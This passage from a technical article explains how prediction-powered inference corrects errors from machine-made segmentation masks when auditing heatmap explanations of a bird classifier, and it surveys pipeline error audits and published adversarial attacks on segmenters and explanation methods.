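(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y) = 0.32 − (0.33 − 0.27) = 0.26

where the first sum runs over the 10,000 photographs and the second over the 200. Because the two samples are independent, their variances add. The standard deviation is 0.10 for the differences and 0.20 for the machine scores, so the 95% interval is

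± 1.96 × √(0.10²/200 + 0.20²/10,000) = ± 1.96 × √(0.000050 + 0.000004) = ± 0.014

The corrected share is therefore 26%, with an interval from about 24.6% to 27.4%. This rules out 32% but supports a claim that about a quarter of the heatmap's score lies on the background.

The result is slightly below the 0.27 from the reference masks because the 200 photographs seem to have a little more score on the background than the whole collection. The machine masks gave 0.33 for the 200 photographs and 0.32 for the 10,000, and the method uses this difference to adjust the estimate.

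The researcher could ignore the machine masks and report only the 0.27. If the reference scores also have a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval would be ±0.028, twice as wide. Matching the precision of the corrected estimate would take about 740 hand-drawn masks. Adding machine masks would barely narrow the corrected estimate's interval, since the 200 photographs with hand-drawn masks account for 93% of its variance. Doubling the hand-drawn masks to 400 would narrow it to about ±0.011.

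Poor machine masks can make the corrected estimate less precise than one from the reference masks alone. When only a small fraction of the data has trusted measurements, the variance of f must be less than twice its covariance with Y for the correction to improve precision (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). If the two scores have equal variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5. In the example it is 0.875. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the machine scores a weight between 0 and 1, which shrinks towards zero when they are uninformative.

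Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets where they knew the true answer. Showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the help of a computer-vision model and 449 without it. Detecting deforestation in the Amazon took 21 trusted labels instead of 35. When they treated the machine predictions as correct, the resulting intervals missed the true value in every application. A separate simulation study, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), confirmed that the method's intervals were valid, whereas the uncorrected approach generally gave invalid results.

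### What the correction assumes

The method makes no assumption about the accuracy of the machine masks, but it does make assumptions about the sample:

- **The 200 photographs must represent the collection.** If annotators skip birds that are hard to see among reeds, the sample will probably contain too few segmentation errors and the correction will be too small.
- **The segmenter must not have learned from the 200 photographs.** Its masks would be unusually good there. If the measured error fell from 0.06 to 0.02 for this reason, the corrected share would be about 0.30 instead of 0.26, with a narrow interval around the wrong value.
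- **Every photograph needs a machine score.** A pipeline that silently drops photographs with empty masks changes the population, so the rule for empty masks has to be the same in both samples.
- **The reference masks must be correct.** The method moves the average towards whatever the annotators drew, including their mistakes.

The researcher can partly check the first assumption by comparing the mean machine scores in the two samples. With 200 photographs, the standard error of the mean is 0.014, so 0.33 and 0.32 are compatible. A sample mean of 0.40 would suggest a problem with the selection. But matching means don't prove that the selection was random, and Song and colleagues advise relying on the study's design instead of statistical tests.

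The researcher can include more photographs with suspicious masks, as long as each photograph's chance of selection is known. A photograph with three times the usual chance then counts for a third as much in the average error. The simple formula assumes equal chances, so this requires a modified version of the method. Including more of these photographs can make the estimate more precise if the suspicious masks contain most of the large errors.

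Small structures are a particular problem for the fourth assumption. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a search for mistakes in human-made masks of blood vessels in CT scans. The method looks for pairs of almost identical patches with very different masks, since at least one mask in each pair is probably wrong. Errors were much more common in vessels with a cross-section below 2 mm² than in those above 5 mm². Reference masks of a bird's legs could have the same problem.

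Even with perfect reference masks, the correction applies only to where the heatmap's score falls. If the heatmap does not reflect how the classifier reached its decision, the explanation is still misleading, even though 0.26 summarizes the heatmap accurately.

### Why it can't repair a single explanation

The correction subtracts the average error, 0.06, from every photograph's machine share, but almost no photograph has exactly that error. If a mask is perfect and the true background share is 0.27, the correction lowers it to 0.21. If the segmenter missed the bird and the machine share is 1.00, the correction gives 0.94, still far from the true 0.27. Because the same amount is subtracted each time, the standard deviation of the individual errors stays at 0.10. Correcting one explanation requires a better mask for that photograph.

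Subtracting the same number from every photograph's score also leaves their order unchanged, so the correction can't show in which photographs the classifier relies most on the background. The segmenter may miss more sparrows than swans, so to report a separate average for each species, the researcher needs a random sample of reference masks for each one.

The method also works for other averages, including the effects in a removal test. In the earlier example, detector errors made the beak look more important than the red patch, with a measured effect of 0.229 for the beak and 0.216 for the patch. Suppose every photograph contains both features and the researcher repeats the removals with hand-drawn masks on a random sample. Adding the average correction, about +0.084 for the patch and +0.011 for the beak, would recover the true effects of 0.30 and 0.24. With 50 photographs per feature,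 the 95% interval for the gap of 0.06 would be about ±0.04, just narrow enough to establish that the patch has the larger effect.

A neuron's label is a name rather than an average, so a researcher can't correct it by subtracting an estimated error. The researcher could still estimate the proportion of neurons whose labels would change if reference masks were used.

### Finding the stage that made the error

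When a detector draws the boxes and a segmenter turns them into masks, the average error of 0.06 doesn't show which of the two to fix. One solution is to check each output by hand and record whether the mistake began in the detector or the segmenter.

Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) carried out a large audit of this kind in *SANEval*, which tests whether image generators follow instructions such as "a pink stop sign and an orange bird". A language model lists the requested objects and their synonyms, and an open-vocabulary detector looks for them. Other language and vision-language models then match the detector's names to the request and read attributes such as colour. Four experts checked 24,012 of the detector's boxes and found 820 errors.

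| Source of the error | Boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 501 | 2.09% |
| Later matching or reading only | 253 | 1.05% |
| Both | 66 | 0.27% |
| Total | 820 | 3.42% |

The detector contributed to 69% of the errors, so it would be the first stage to improve. The stages also tend to fail on the same boxes. If they failed independently, both would have failed on about 8 boxes, but both failed on 66. Difficult images may confuse both stages, or a bad box may cause the later mistake. Either way, multiplying the error rates of the separate stages would give the wrong rate for the pipeline.

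SANEval involves no classifier or heatmap and uses generated images, so the 3.42% doesn't apply to an explanation pipeline. The procedure does, but so does its main limitation, which is that the experts checked only boxes the detector returned. This measures precision and leaves out missed objects. Turning off the synonyms and name matching lowered scores by 43% to 76%, depending on the task, and reduced the kinds of object the detector found in the counting task from 118 to 77. Wording therefore had a large effect on what the pipeline found, and an audit of returned boxes can't detect most of that effect. For the bird classifier, people would need to search the whole photograph for birds, including any without a box.

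Although 96.6% of the boxes were correct, SANEval's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with human ratings of the images, and 0.10 when Pramanik and colleagues didn't round the average ratings. An explanation pipeline could similarly have accurate masks but an unfaithful heatmap.

The researcher can replace one stage at a time with human work to measure how much each stage changes the result, which error counts don't show. Suppose the background share on the 200 photographs is 0.33 with machine boxes and masks, 0.28 when the segmenter receives hand-drawn boxes, and 0.27 with hand-drawn masks. The boxes then account for 0.05 of the error and the outlines for 0.01. *VIGIL* more simply sorts its hand-checked images into two groups, according to whether SAM 3 got every box right, and reports results for each group.

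### Deliberate errors

The audit so far assumes that mask errors are accidental. Someone could also alter a photograph so that the segmenter fails while the classifier still gives the correct label. The reported background share would change even if the heatmap stayed the same.

No published attack appears to target a separate detector or segmenter to change an explanation while keeping the classifier's prediction fixed. Researchers have separately demonstrated attacks on detectors or segmenters and attacks that change an explanation without changing the prediction.

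Attacks on segmenters can imitate the errors that damage explanations most. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) made chosen objects vanish, appear or move in segmentations of street scenes while leaving the other labels intact. Such a mask looks normal to anyone who doesn't compare it with the photograph.

SAM proved vulnerable to altered images soon after its release. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* that it coped well with most ordinary damage to images, such as fog or coarse pixels, but less well with blur. Changes designed to mislead it did more harm, and the strongest lowered its mean IoU from 0.95 to about 0.60 on images from SAM's own dataset. Croce and Hein (2023) showed in *Segment (Almost) Nothing* that one altered image could spoil the masks for many different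 prompts. Changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can't see, was often enough. These results predate SAM 3 and don't show how vulnerable it is.

Other attacks change the explanation directly but keep the label. *eXIAA* (2025) presents one for heatmaps, and *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) presents one for vision-language models such as CLIP. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked concept bottleneck models by removing concepts from the explanation, adding false ones, or both. In one example, a knee X-ray kept its correct severity grade, but the model reported bone spurs that weren't there. The attack targeted the model's own concept scores, so it needed no separate detector. Models that learned concepts and classes together were more vulnerable than those that learned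 the concepts first.

LIME comes closest to the missing case, because its explanation depends on an automatic segmentation of the same image. Hryniewska and colleagues note that LIME is particularly sensitive to small changes such as added noise, and attribute this to how algorithms choose the superpixels. This weakness is accidental, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

A random sample of reference masks protects only partly against a deliberate attack. If an attacker makes the segmenter miss the bird in 1% of the photographs, the average background share rises by less than 0.01, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of the altered photographs. The corrected average would still be nearly right, but the explanation of each altered photograph would be completely wrong. Comparing the photograph's mask with one from an unrelated segmenter might reveal the error, unless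 the attacker had planned to fool both segmenters.
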